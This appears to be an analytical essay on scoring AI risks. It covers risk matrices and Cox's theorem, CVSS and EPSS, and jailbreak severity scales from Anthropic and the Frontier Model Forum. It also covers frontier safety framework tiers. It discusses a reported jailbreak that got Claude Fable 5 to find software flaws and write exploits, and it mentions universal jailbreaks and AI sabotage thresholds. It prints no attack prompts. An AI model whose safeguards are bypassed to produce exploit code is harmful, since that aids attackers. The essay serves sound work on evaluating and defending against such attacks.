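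Small changes in an estimate can also change a score too much. If B's likelihood rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, its score jumps from 6 to 9, while its expected harm rises by only 4%. Moving the category boundary has the same effect. Thomas and colleagues varied the width of the categories and found that, in most of the numbering schemes they tried, small changes in the ranges could produce large changes in the ranking. Krisper notes that in the car industry, one borderline judgement can move a component from the strictest safety grade to the next strictest and halve the work of developing it.

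Bands distort spending for the same reason. Suppose one programme would cut B's likelihood from 4.5% to 1.1%, and another would cut A's from 6% to 4.9%. The first would prevent 3,060 expected deaths but leave B's score at 6. The second would prevent only 12 but lower A's score from 9 to 6. An official who has to show progress on the matrix would choose the second. People do seem to respond this way. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind the matrix experiments by Sutherland and colleagues, reports that people's decisions were biased towards moving a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

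Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, and some are more serious for AI threats than for car parts. One is that a single score hides the assessor's uncertainty. An assessor who thinks the chance of an AI-assisted attack is between 0.1% and 10% has to choose one of three likelihood levels, which at severity level 3 means a score of 3, 6 or 9. Readers see only the chosen score and can't distinguish it from one based on years of accident data. Another problem is slow feedback. Years may pass between a rating and the event that would test it, and by then the raters may have left. Krisper admits that slow feedback affects numerical estimates too.

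Combined tiers can also underrate small harms that happen often. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks rated under an older version of the American military standard. A leak of one ounce five times an hour rates Medium, and a leak of ten pounds once a week rates High, although the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. Rating one phishing email instead of five years of phishing leads to the same error.

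### Cox's conditions and the grids they allow

Some of these errors come from careless design, so it is worth asking how good a carefully designed matrix could be. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined this mathematically, defining the true size of a risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the three conditions he set:

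- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in the top tier is larger than every risk in the bottom tier.
- **Betweenness.** A line that rises in both likelihood and severity, from a bottom-tier cell to a top-tier cell, must pass through at least one cell of an intermediate tier. A small increase in both ratings therefore can't take a risk straight from the bottom tier to the top.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size should get the same tier. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal risk slope downwards while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical, so Cox requires it only for the extreme tiers. A cell is top-tier if it contains risks as large as those in other top-tier cells and none as small as any in a bottom-tier cell. The opposite holds for bottom-tier cells. A cell may be intermediate only if it lies between a top and a bottom cell, or contains both risks larger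 than some in the top tier and risks smaller than some in the bottom tier.

These conditions restrict the grid severely. First, a top-tier cell cannot share an edge with a bottom-tier cell. The line of equal risk through the middle of that edge would slope down through both cells, so some risks in the bottom-tier cell would be larger than some in the top-tier cell. Second, no cell in the lowest likelihood row or the lowest severity column can be top-tier, because each of those cells contains risks close to zero. A matrix therefore needs at least three tiers.

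Cox's theorem goes further. With all three conditions, every cell in the lowest row and lowest column must be in the bottom tier, and no cell in the second row or second column can be in the top tier. Only one three-tier arrangement is then possible for a grid with four levels on each axis:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Low | Medium | High | High |
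| 3 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 2 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A three-by-three grid also has just one arrangement, with only the top right cell rated High. Krisper adds that a five-by-five grid has two, and that these arrangements apply to scales with equal steps.

Most AI assessments use unequal steps, so they don't have to copy this table, but the argument about the lowest row still applies whenever the lowest band goes down to zero, as "under 1%" does. Threat C shares its cell with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing 20 million people, or 0.00002 expected deaths. A 0.5% chance of five deaths is a larger risk, yet it belongs in the bottom corner of the grid. A weakly consistent matrix therefore can't put C's cell in the top tier, even though C itself has 100,000 expected deaths.

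Splitting the lowest band solves this. On the British scale, C falls in the 0.2–1% band, where the smallest risk at severity level 5 is a 0.2% chance of 10 million deaths, or 20,000 expected deaths. The assessor can then rate that cell critical without contradiction.

Designers can check the first two rules by eye. The current American military grid passes, since none of its High cells touches a Low one or sits in the lowest row or column. Thomas and colleagues examined matrices from papers that recommended the method. Most had inconsistently coloured cells, and some had red cells that were less risky than some of the yellow ones.

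Even a consistent matrix leaves most pairs of threats undecided. According to Cox, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs, for example less than 10%. The three-by-three grid shows why the figure is so low. Weak consistency guarantees the order only when one risk is High and the other Low. If risks are spread evenly over the grid's nine cells, one of which is High and five Low, the chance of drawing such a pair is

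2 × 1/9 × 5/9 ≈ 12%

The tiers may rank many of the other pairs correctly, but a reader can't tell which ones. Talbot replies that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of random pairs. That may be true when the estimates are vague, but 66 and 4,050 expected deaths are easy to rank, and the matrix discards that information.

### How a matrix can do worse than chance

Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe threats on a list are generally less likely. In that case, using the matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

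The three invented threats follow this pattern, with likelihood falling as deaths rise from A to B to C. Multiplying the levels puts all three pairs in the wrong order, whereas a coin flip would order each pair correctly half the time.

The same thing can happen without any multiplication. Take a two-by-two grid where both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. A risk is high if it is above 0.5 on both scales, medium if it is above on one, and low if it is above on neither. Now suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75:

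| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Tier | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

On this line, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low, so anyone who followed the tiers would always deal with the smaller risk first.

It is hard to measure whether less likely AI threats tend to have larger impacts, because the worst ones have never happened. The closest comparison is terrorism, where Rozell says the least likely events commonly have the largest impact. Many AI threats are forms of terrorism or crime, ranging from frequent fraud to an engineered pandemic.

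The way people write assessments probably strengthens the pattern. If one rater chooses a mild, likely cyberattack and another chooses an extreme, unlikely biological attack, those choices alone create a negative correlation between likelihood and severity. Raters also tend to leave out threats that are both improbable and minor, so the unlikely threats that remain are mostly severe.

A matrix compares threats at one date. More capable AI could make many threats both more likely and more severe from one year to the next, but at any given date a 30% chance of costly fraud can still appear beside a 0.5% chance of a pandemic.

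An assessor can check a finished list by ranking the threats once by likelihood and once by severity. If the more likely threats are mostly the less severe ones, the matrix is unreliable for that list, and the assessor should compare the estimates directly.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot agrees with many of these criticisms but thinks they overlook the purpose of a matrix. He says it gives a rough order of priority, keeps a workshop focused and prompts discussion that may be more useful than the rating. He thinks it hardly matters whether a risk ranks third or fourth if it will get attention either way. In his view, the risk manager should make the spending decisions and also compare the costs and benefits of each remedy. Talbot also objects that critics test poorly defined matrices without the information that goes into them, which he likens to judging a drug by a laboratory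 study of its lethal dose.

His example is a leaking pipe that makes a kitchen floor slippery. The assessors first call a minor injury unlikely, then read the incident reports and find more than seven such falls in ten years. They also realise that an internal committee would scrutinise any accident. The rating rises from Very Low to Low, which is still near the bottom of the list, but a plumber is cheap, so it makes sense to repair the pipe. The useful part of the assessment was checking the records, since the rating had little to do with the decision.

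This is a fair defence of a matrix used by the people who filled it in. It is weaker for a published assessment, because a minister who reads only the tiers hasn't heard the workshop discussion behind them. AI assessors also don't usually have ten years of incident reports to correct their first guess. Cox himself says that people should use matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgements behind them, but he doesn't call for a ban.

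The screening argument also depends on how the levels are combined. Suppose an assessor multiplies the severity and likelihood levels and examines only threats that score 9 or more. This keeps A but drops B and C. To screen safely, the assessor should keep every threat that rates high on severity, whatever its likelihood, and accept that some will turn out to be negligible. Spending a few days examining one of those is much better than overlooking an engineered pandemic.

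Rozell rejects the matrix even when time is very short. He prefers a simple numerical model with only the most essential factors, or else informal expert judgement, whose subjectivity is at least not hidden behind a procedure. Thomas and colleagues found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions, but the case against matrices also consists largely of proofs and constructed examples. Neither side has followed real organisations to see which method led to better choices.

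Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people read risk matrices. In their first experiment, 1,426 members of the British public saw hypothetical flood risks in an ordinary matrix, one of two redesigned matrices or a short paragraph of text, then answered 18 questions comparing the risks. People who saw the ordinary matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those who saw the text averaged 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the worst corner did significantly better than those who saw the text, and they still averaged just 7.75.

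Labels that rise in proportion to the values, from 1 to 625, helped much more. In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, those who saw these labels averaged 10.4 correct answers, against 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. The advantage remained after the researchers removed questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels. People who saw text with the new labels and a separate key did about as well as those who saw the matrices, averaging 10.9, so most of the benefit seems to come from the labels rather than the grid. The study used only one or two risks at a time, and a matrix may help more when there are twenty. Better labels also can't restore the detail lost by grouping values into bands, so A and B would still have the same severity label.

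### Finer bands and harms without a common unit

The most useful repair is to make the bands on both scales grow by the same factor. With tenfold steps, likelihood could be level 1 from 0.1% to 1%, level 2 from 1% to 10% and level 3 above that. The severity level could be the number of zeros in the death toll after rounding down, so that 1,000 to 9,999 deaths is level 3. Adding the levels for the invented threats then gives:

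| Threat | Likelihood level | Severity level | Sum | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 66 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4,050 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 8 | 100,000 |

The order is now right. Each sum covers a hundredfold range of expected deaths, so if two sums differ by at least 2, the higher one always belongs to the worse threat. A difference of 1, as between A and B, makes this likely but not certain. However, raters now have to estimate death tolls to within a factor of ten, which means they are already making rough numerical estimates.

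Weather forecasters face a similar problem when they use matrices to issue warnings. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) say that matrices can produce perverse warnings and that there has been no objective way to check them. They propose a framework with rules for keeping warnings consistent and a method for checking them. Forecasters can compare a warning with the weather a few days later. Raters of AI catastrophes have no such record, so they could borrow the consistency rules but not much of the checking method.

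None of this helps when the harms have no common unit. Vei and colleagues argue that agreement on numerical measures is nearly impossible when AI harms range from mental distress to damaged reputations. They instead use people's rankings of recorded incidents to measure how concentrated each kind of harm is at a few levels of severity. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the ranking of harm types stayed stable when the researchers changed the order of severity or added noise to the ratings. But the method covers only harms that have already happened, and planners can't use a measure of concentration to estimate how likely the next case is.

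An assessor who won't decide how many lost lives are as bad as a lost election can rate each kind of harm separately on an ordinal scale, and call one threat worse than another only when it is clearly worse on every scale. Some pairs will stay unranked, which shows the reader that ordering them depends on a value judgement. In a single tier, that judgement would be left unstated.

### Expected harm and irreversible outcomes

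The comparisons so far have judged tiers by how well they match expected harm. Rozell notes that some critics find expected values too narrow a measure of risk. Wall also says that an assessment needs to include how the decision-maker feels about the outcomes, as well as what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. In his example, a manager simulates 20 years of earthquake costs and judges them against a reference point that separates gains from losses. If the reference point is 20, the manager sees a significant risk and looks for ways to reduce it. If it is above about 27.8, the same costs no longer count as a significant risk.

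One way to express such attitudes is to raise the number of deaths to a power before multiplying by the probability. A power above 1 means that one disaster with a million deaths is worse than a thousand disasters with a thousand deaths each. Wall cites psychological studies that put the power for losses between about 0.5 and 0.8, which means that people feel each additional loss less than the one before. This describes how people react, and it would be a strange principle for a government to adopt when counting lives. Add a threat D, with a 10% chance of 1 million deaths, which has the same expected harm as C:

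| Power applied to deaths | C: 0.5% chance of 20 million | D: 10% chance of 1 million | Worse threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 645 | 1,585 | D |
| 1 (expected harm) | 100,000 | 100,000 | Equal |
| 1.2 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million | C |

Choosing a simple scoring rule also means judging how much weight to give catastrophe. On the original scales, multiplication ranks D above C (12 to 5), while using the higher of the two levels ranks C above D (5 to 4). An author who picks a rule for convenience still makes that judgment, probably without noticing.

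Whether a harm is irreversible is a separate question from how large it is, but an assessor can answer part of the objection to expected harm by counting the harm fully. Human extinction would end present lives and prevent all later ones, and an assessor who thinks those later lives matter can include them in the total.

Averages are a good guide when a society faces many separate risks and can recover from the ones that go badly. They are a worse guide to irreversible losses, because even a small risk adds up when a society accepts it repeatedly. Suppose the chance of permanent collapse is 1% a year. Over five years that is 4.9%, which is only level 2 on the likelihood scale used here. If the yearly risk stays the same and assessors accept it each time, the chance of collapse within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For irreversible threats, assessors should report the long-run chance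 as well as the five-year one.

Giving extra weight to catastrophe makes the ranking depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can check. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, about twice as many as B. If the chance is one in 100 million, the figure is 80, close to A. Nobody could use evidence about AI to distinguish those two probabilities, and any power above 1 would make the result depend on them even more.

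A workable compromise is to rank most threats by expected harm and use a separate published rule for irreversible ones. For example, the assessor could mark every threat that might cause permanent damage, and put it in the top tier if its chance of happening during the assessment period is above 0.1%. Some readers will want a higher or lower threshold, but because the rule is published, they can see which threats would change tier if the assessor moved it.

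## Scoring schemes borrowed from software vulnerabilities

A large company may learn of thousands of flaws in its software each year and have time to fix only some of them. Security teams therefore score each flaw, and AI developers have begun to copy their methods to score jailbreaks. Like a risk matrix, these schemes combine several ratings into one label. But each label applies to a single flaw, which is at most one step toward harm.

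### DREAD

In the early 2000s Microsoft engineers scored flaws with a scheme called DREAD, after the initials of the five things it covers:

| Element | Question |
|---|---|
| Damage | How much harm would an attack do? |
| Reproducibility | How reliably does the attack work? |
| Exploitability | How easy is it to carry out? |
| Affected users | How many people would it hit? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker find the flaw? |

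In a common version, engineers score each answer from 0 to 10 and take the average. A flaw that exposes every patient's medical records but takes rare skill to exploit might score 10, 1, 1, 10 and 3, for an average of 5. A flaw that lets anyone vandalise a few profile pages might score 2, 10, 10, 1 and 10, for an average of 6.6. The vandalism flaw ranks first because averaging lets its ease of exploitation make up for how little damage it does.

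Microsoft had stopped using DREAD by 2008, mainly because engineers gave the same flaw different scores and argued over the results. Discoverability caused particular trouble because a low score rewards a company for keeping a flaw quiet and becomes wrong once somebody publishes the details. Some teams responded by giving every flaw a 10 for discoverability, which adds the same amount to each total and so can't affect the ranking.

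### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) replaces marks out of ten with a short list of fixed choices. It has been the standard way to communicate the severity of software flaws for nearly two decades, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, an analyst makes eight choices to get the base score:

| Group | Metrics |
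|---|---|
| How hard the attack is | Where the attacker must be; how complex the attack is; what access rights it needs; whether a victim has to do something |
| How far it spreads | Whether the damage reaches beyond the flawed component |
| What it damages | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high |

Each choice has a fixed number. If the damage stays within the flawed component, the formula is

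impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

where C, I and A are the three kinds of damage, and V, X, P and U are the four metrics for difficulty, in the order of the table. The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

Take a flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit without an account or a victim's help, and that gives the attacker complete control. C, I and A are each 0.56, V is 0.85, X is 0.77, and P and U are each 0.85. Impact is then 5.87 and exploitability 3.89, for a score of 9.8. If the attacker needs local access to the machine, V drops to 0.55 and the score to 8.4. The cut-offs are:

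| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 9.0–10.0 | Critical |
| 7.0–8.9 | High |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium |
| 0.1–3.9 | Low |
| 0 | None |

The first version of the flaw is critical and the second is high. Version 4.0, published in 2023, changed the metrics and the calculation but kept these cut-offs.

The CVSS base score measures severity. It includes how easy an attack would be, but it doesn't estimate the chance that anyone will attempt one, so a flaw rated 9.8 may be one that criminals never exploit. CVSS has optional metrics for threats and for an organisation's own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber says that most organisations never used them. Studies of CVSS raters have also found that analysts can disagree about which values to give each metric.

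Fixing flaws in order of score can have serious consequences. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that using CVSS severity alone to measure risk was equivalent to picking flaws to fix at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair requirements on CVSS and moved to a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

### EPSS, the missing half

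The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates something CVSS leaves out, the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of the flaw and data from companies that monitor attacks. Because EPSS predicts a defined event within a defined period, people can check its estimates a month later, which they can't do with CVSS scores.

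Suppose a company has time to fix one flaw this week. Flaw J has a CVSS score of 9.8 and, according to EPSS, a 0.1% chance of exploitation within 30 days. Flaw K scores 7.5 and has a 40% chance. J ranks first by CVSS score, but attackers are 400 times as likely to exploit K. Assuming the company's exposure to each flaw is typical, fixing J first makes sense only if an attack through J would do the company more than 400 times as much damage as one through K. The CVSS scores can't show whether it would, because the gap between 7.5 and 9.8 doesn't correspond to any particular ratio of damage. EPSS can't either, because it doesn't account for what the flawed machine does for the company.

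Resilient Cyber reports that a team using the third version of EPSS can cover the same amount of risk with one-eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. This is the best evidence in the field for estimating likelihood from data, separately from severity.

But it is also the part that transfers least well to AI threats. EPSS works because attackers exploit software flaws constantly and defenders record the attacks, so the model can learn which kinds of flaw attract them. Developers could perhaps collect similar records of jailbreaks that criminals reuse, but nobody can collect them for engineered pandemics.

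### Two scales for jailbreaks

AI developers have borrowed the severity half. Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) in July 2026, after listing the four criteria in an announcement on 30 June. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks. It has four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as much with existing tools | Output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
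| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain involves skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation involves skill at using language models. A jailbreak might help an expert hacker a great deal yet need an expert in prompting to make it work. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

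Capability gain is scored up to 4. If it scores 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which can be CJS-0, CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). The highest totals fall in CJS-4, according to IT Brief. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one, and averaging the levels of a group of jailbreaks would make no sense.

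Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model's output is dangerous enough on its own (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one.

This rule makes it harder for a company to downgrade an embarrassing finding, but it also biases the final levels upward. Suppose the formula gives a level one step too low in 20% of cases and one step too high in another 20%. If assessors correct every error the rule allows them to, a fifth of the final levels will be too high and none will be too low. The rule also doesn't constrain the scores that go into the sum, so an assessor who wants a low level can still get one by scoring the capability gain as 0.

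In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, released Version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

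Assessors score each of the Forum's axes from 0 to 3. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as capable in an attack as one with no safeguards, and a 3 for scope means the technique works across at least two unrelated categories of attack. Gain and scope are combined into a severity rating, deployment and discovery into a likelihood rating, and the two together give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a famous, easy jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0, but they can do so through their ordinary policies.

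The Forum's grouping is clearer than a single sum, but its "likelihood" measures how easily someone could find and use a jailbreak. Unlike the likelihood in a threat assessment, it covers no set period and doesn't estimate how many people would want to use one. A technique that any novice can look up gets the top score for discovery, however many criminals are interested in it. In this respect, the Forum's "likelihood" is more like the exploitability part of CVSS than like EPSS.

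### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Its examples imagine that somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw at different dates:

| | December 2021 | Today |
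|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| What other tools can do | None can find it | Every scanner detects it |
| Capability gain | Above 0 | 0 |
| Result | Scoring continues, and the level depends on the other axes | CJS-0 |

The model behaves identically in both columns, but the level falls to zero because other tools have caught up. The level measures how much worse the jailbreak makes things, whereas a CVSS score measures how bad a flaw is. Log4Shell's CVSS score is 10.0, and scanners that can detect the flaw haven't lowered it, because an attacker can do just as much damage to an unpatched machine.

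The baseline can move quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, with the best closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer scenarios. With a lag of seven months, a jailbreak that gives attackers a new capability in January may give them nothing they can't get from an open model by August, even if nobody fixes it.

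A jailbreak's score can fall while the threat of attack grows. Suppose that in January a criminal group has a 1% chance of a successful attack with ordinary tools and a 5% chance with the jailbroken model. By August, an open model gives every such group a 5% chance. The jailbreak's gain has fallen from 4 percentage points to 0, but groups that never had the jailbreak are now five times as likely to succeed. Someone rating "AI-assisted cyberattack" should therefore raise the threat's likelihood as the developer lowers the jailbreak's score.

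A relative baseline can also hide a danger that developers create together. If five companies release equally capable models and the same jailbreak works on all of them, each company can point to the other four and report no gain for attackers. Each score may be correct, since fixing one model would achieve little while the others remained open to attack. But somebody also has to rate the combined effect of all five models compared with a world without them, which a scale for single jailbreaks doesn't do.

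### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. On 30 June it announced that the model was returning. Resilient Cyber, the source for these dates, traces the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had allegedly found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them.

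The government saw a national security risk, because anyone who could repeat the technique might gain an offensive tool. Anthropic called the reported bypass a borderline case involving routine defensive work. It said its tests showed that less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models from other companies, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the same demonstrations. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* also describes the alleged jailbreak as narrow.

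The government was worried about what the jailbroken model could do, while Anthropic's reply was about how much capability it added. On the CJS scale, Anthropic's account would give a capability gain of 0, which by itself would make the rating CJS-0.

The government's position still has some merit. A demonstration shows only the minimum that a jailbreak can unlock, so weaker models that reproduce it may still fail at harder tasks that the same technique would open up in Fable 5. The evidence about weaker models also came from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. And Anthropic itself classes writing exploits as "high-risk dual use", a category it expects to block in Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. But if widely available models could do everything that the jailbreak unlocked, suspending one of them would have done little to stop attackers and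 would have deprived defenders of a useful tool.

A shared scale wouldn't have settled the argument, but it would have given both sides the same test, which is whether the jailbroken Fable 5 does better than the best available alternatives on a set of harder tasks. The independent check that did take place covered only the repair, not how serious the flaw had been. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that runs alongside the model, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

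It also matters who writes the scale. Anthropic published its criteria as the dispute was ending, and its defence had relied on the one criterion that can reduce a rating to zero by itself. I think the criterion is sensible, but a government might reasonably want the total capability reported alongside the gain.

### When it is sound to add the scores

Both scales add the scores from their axes. As with the risk matrix, adding is sound only if the axes are logarithmic and one step on any axis multiplies the danger by the same factor.

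Discoverability is unlikely to meet this condition. When a technique known to ten people appears on a public website, ten million people may be able to read it, and no plausible step in ease of use is as large as that millionfold increase. Even a smaller difference between the axes can distort the totals. Suppose each point of capability gain multiplies the danger by 10 and each point on the Forum's other three axes multiplies it by 2. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and 1 on one other axis has a total of 4, as does a jailbreak that scores 1 on all four axes. But the first is 2,000 times as dangerous as a jailbreak that scores 0 on every axis, and the second is only 80 times as dangerous. Capping the rating by capability gain would limit such errors but not remove them.

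The axes also have to be independent. Suppose that 1,000 criminals want to use a jailbreak, 10% of them could find it, and 10% could make it work. If the two abilities are unrelated, 10 people can do both, but if the same people have both abilities, 100 can. Adding the scores for discovery and deployment treats the abilities as unrelated, so it would understate the number of capable attackers by a factor of ten if the same people have both. An assessor can avoid this by scoring ease of deployment only for the people who could find the jailbreak.

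Breadth raises a subtler difficulty. If a broader jailbreak lets an attacker hit more targets, total harm is the gain per target multiplied by the number of targets, so adding logarithmic scores is right. But Anthropic notes that a broad technique is also more likely to cover every step of an attack that needs several. In that case the gains multiply from one step to the next. Let the gain score be the number of times the jailbreak doubles the chance of success at each step it helps with, and the breadth score be the number of steps it covers:

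| Gain | Steps covered | Sum | Chance of the whole attack multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 512 |

The multiplier is 2 to the power of gain × breadth, so an assessor should multiply the two scores instead of adding them. This assumes the starting chances are low enough that none reaches 100% after multiplication. The jailbreak's sum of 6 looks only a little worse than the others' sums of 4, but the jailbreak is at least 32 times as helpful to the attacker.

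Some schemes add quantities that aren't logarithmic at all. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores techniques out of 10 with a weighted sum, and its worked example breaks down like this:

| Factor | Result | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors affected | 3 of 5 | 25% | 1.50 |
| Models affected | 7 of 10 | 15% | 1.05 |
| Subjects it transfers to | 2 of 3 | 30% | 2.00 |
| Average fidelity of the output | 80% | 30% | 2.40 |
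| Total | | | 6.95 |

If fidelity fell to zero, the technique would still score 4.55 for its reach, although its output would be worthless. Anthropic's scale avoids this mistake because scoring stops at zero capability gain. A weighted sum can still be useful for comparing techniques that all work.

### From a jailbreak's score to a threat's tier

A jailbreak's score also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems by itself. The same technique may work on both, but only the second can shut down a live system. The author argues that any jailbreak scale will need to account for what the model can access, what it can do on its own and what the consequences would be.

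The AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, is broader. It covers jailbreaks, tampering with training data and misaligned AI agents, and had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. It starts with the risks of agents and borrows from the decision-tree approach that CISA adopted. Resilient Cyber considers OWASP the most natural place to maintain a common jailbreak scale, because companies would otherwise maintain the system that rates their own products. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the OWASP project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not end it.

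None of these scores can go straight into the tier column of a threat assessment. A jailbreak is one step in an attack tree, and an attacker usually needs only one that works. AI Frontiers reports that research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models. Suppose a model has 50 such jailbreaks and the developer has a 95% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one still works is

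1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The developer's records would show almost every critical finding as closed, but an assessor estimating the probability for that step of the tree should enter about 92%.

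## How AI developers and regulators set their tiers

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before anyone knows which jailbreaks will work on it. Most developers base the choice on what the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, matched levels of ability to required protections called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. Other companies wrote similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

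### What puts a model in a tier

The frameworks share a basic design, but they differ in what they count as a tier and in where likelihood comes in:

| Framework | What puts a model in a tier | Who decides | Where likelihood enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open unprecedented ones | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | In choosing which dangers to track and judging whether safeguards are sufficient |
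| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could add to severe harm without further safeguards | The company's governance bodies | In the scenarios behind each level |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | It reaches a tier that the developer has defined | The developer, which answers to the EU's AI Office | Optional |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It crosses one of four thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | In a separate risk report |

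OpenAI's two labels, High and Critical, use the same definition of severe harm but differ in what the model can do. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Both need safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level.

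The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to write their own tiers. The tiers for each serious risk must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Developers may add risk estimates to the tiers, or use other acceptance criteria where tiers don't suit the risk. They must also justify the risk they accept.

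*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Californian law goes further by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and allowing fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them. The law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out four thresholds. Each combines an ability with an outcome:

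| Threshold | Ability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Potentially catastrophic damage |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Does work for which a well-funded team would otherwise need one of a few world-leading specialists | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
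| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has wide access to sensitive assets, and some capacity for acting alone and for deception | Sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research and development | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | The other threats arrive very quickly, or the balance of power shifts |

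None of the four includes a probability. The third comes closest, because it must be "plausible" that the systems could carry out the sabotage, but Anthropic doesn't put a number on "plausible".

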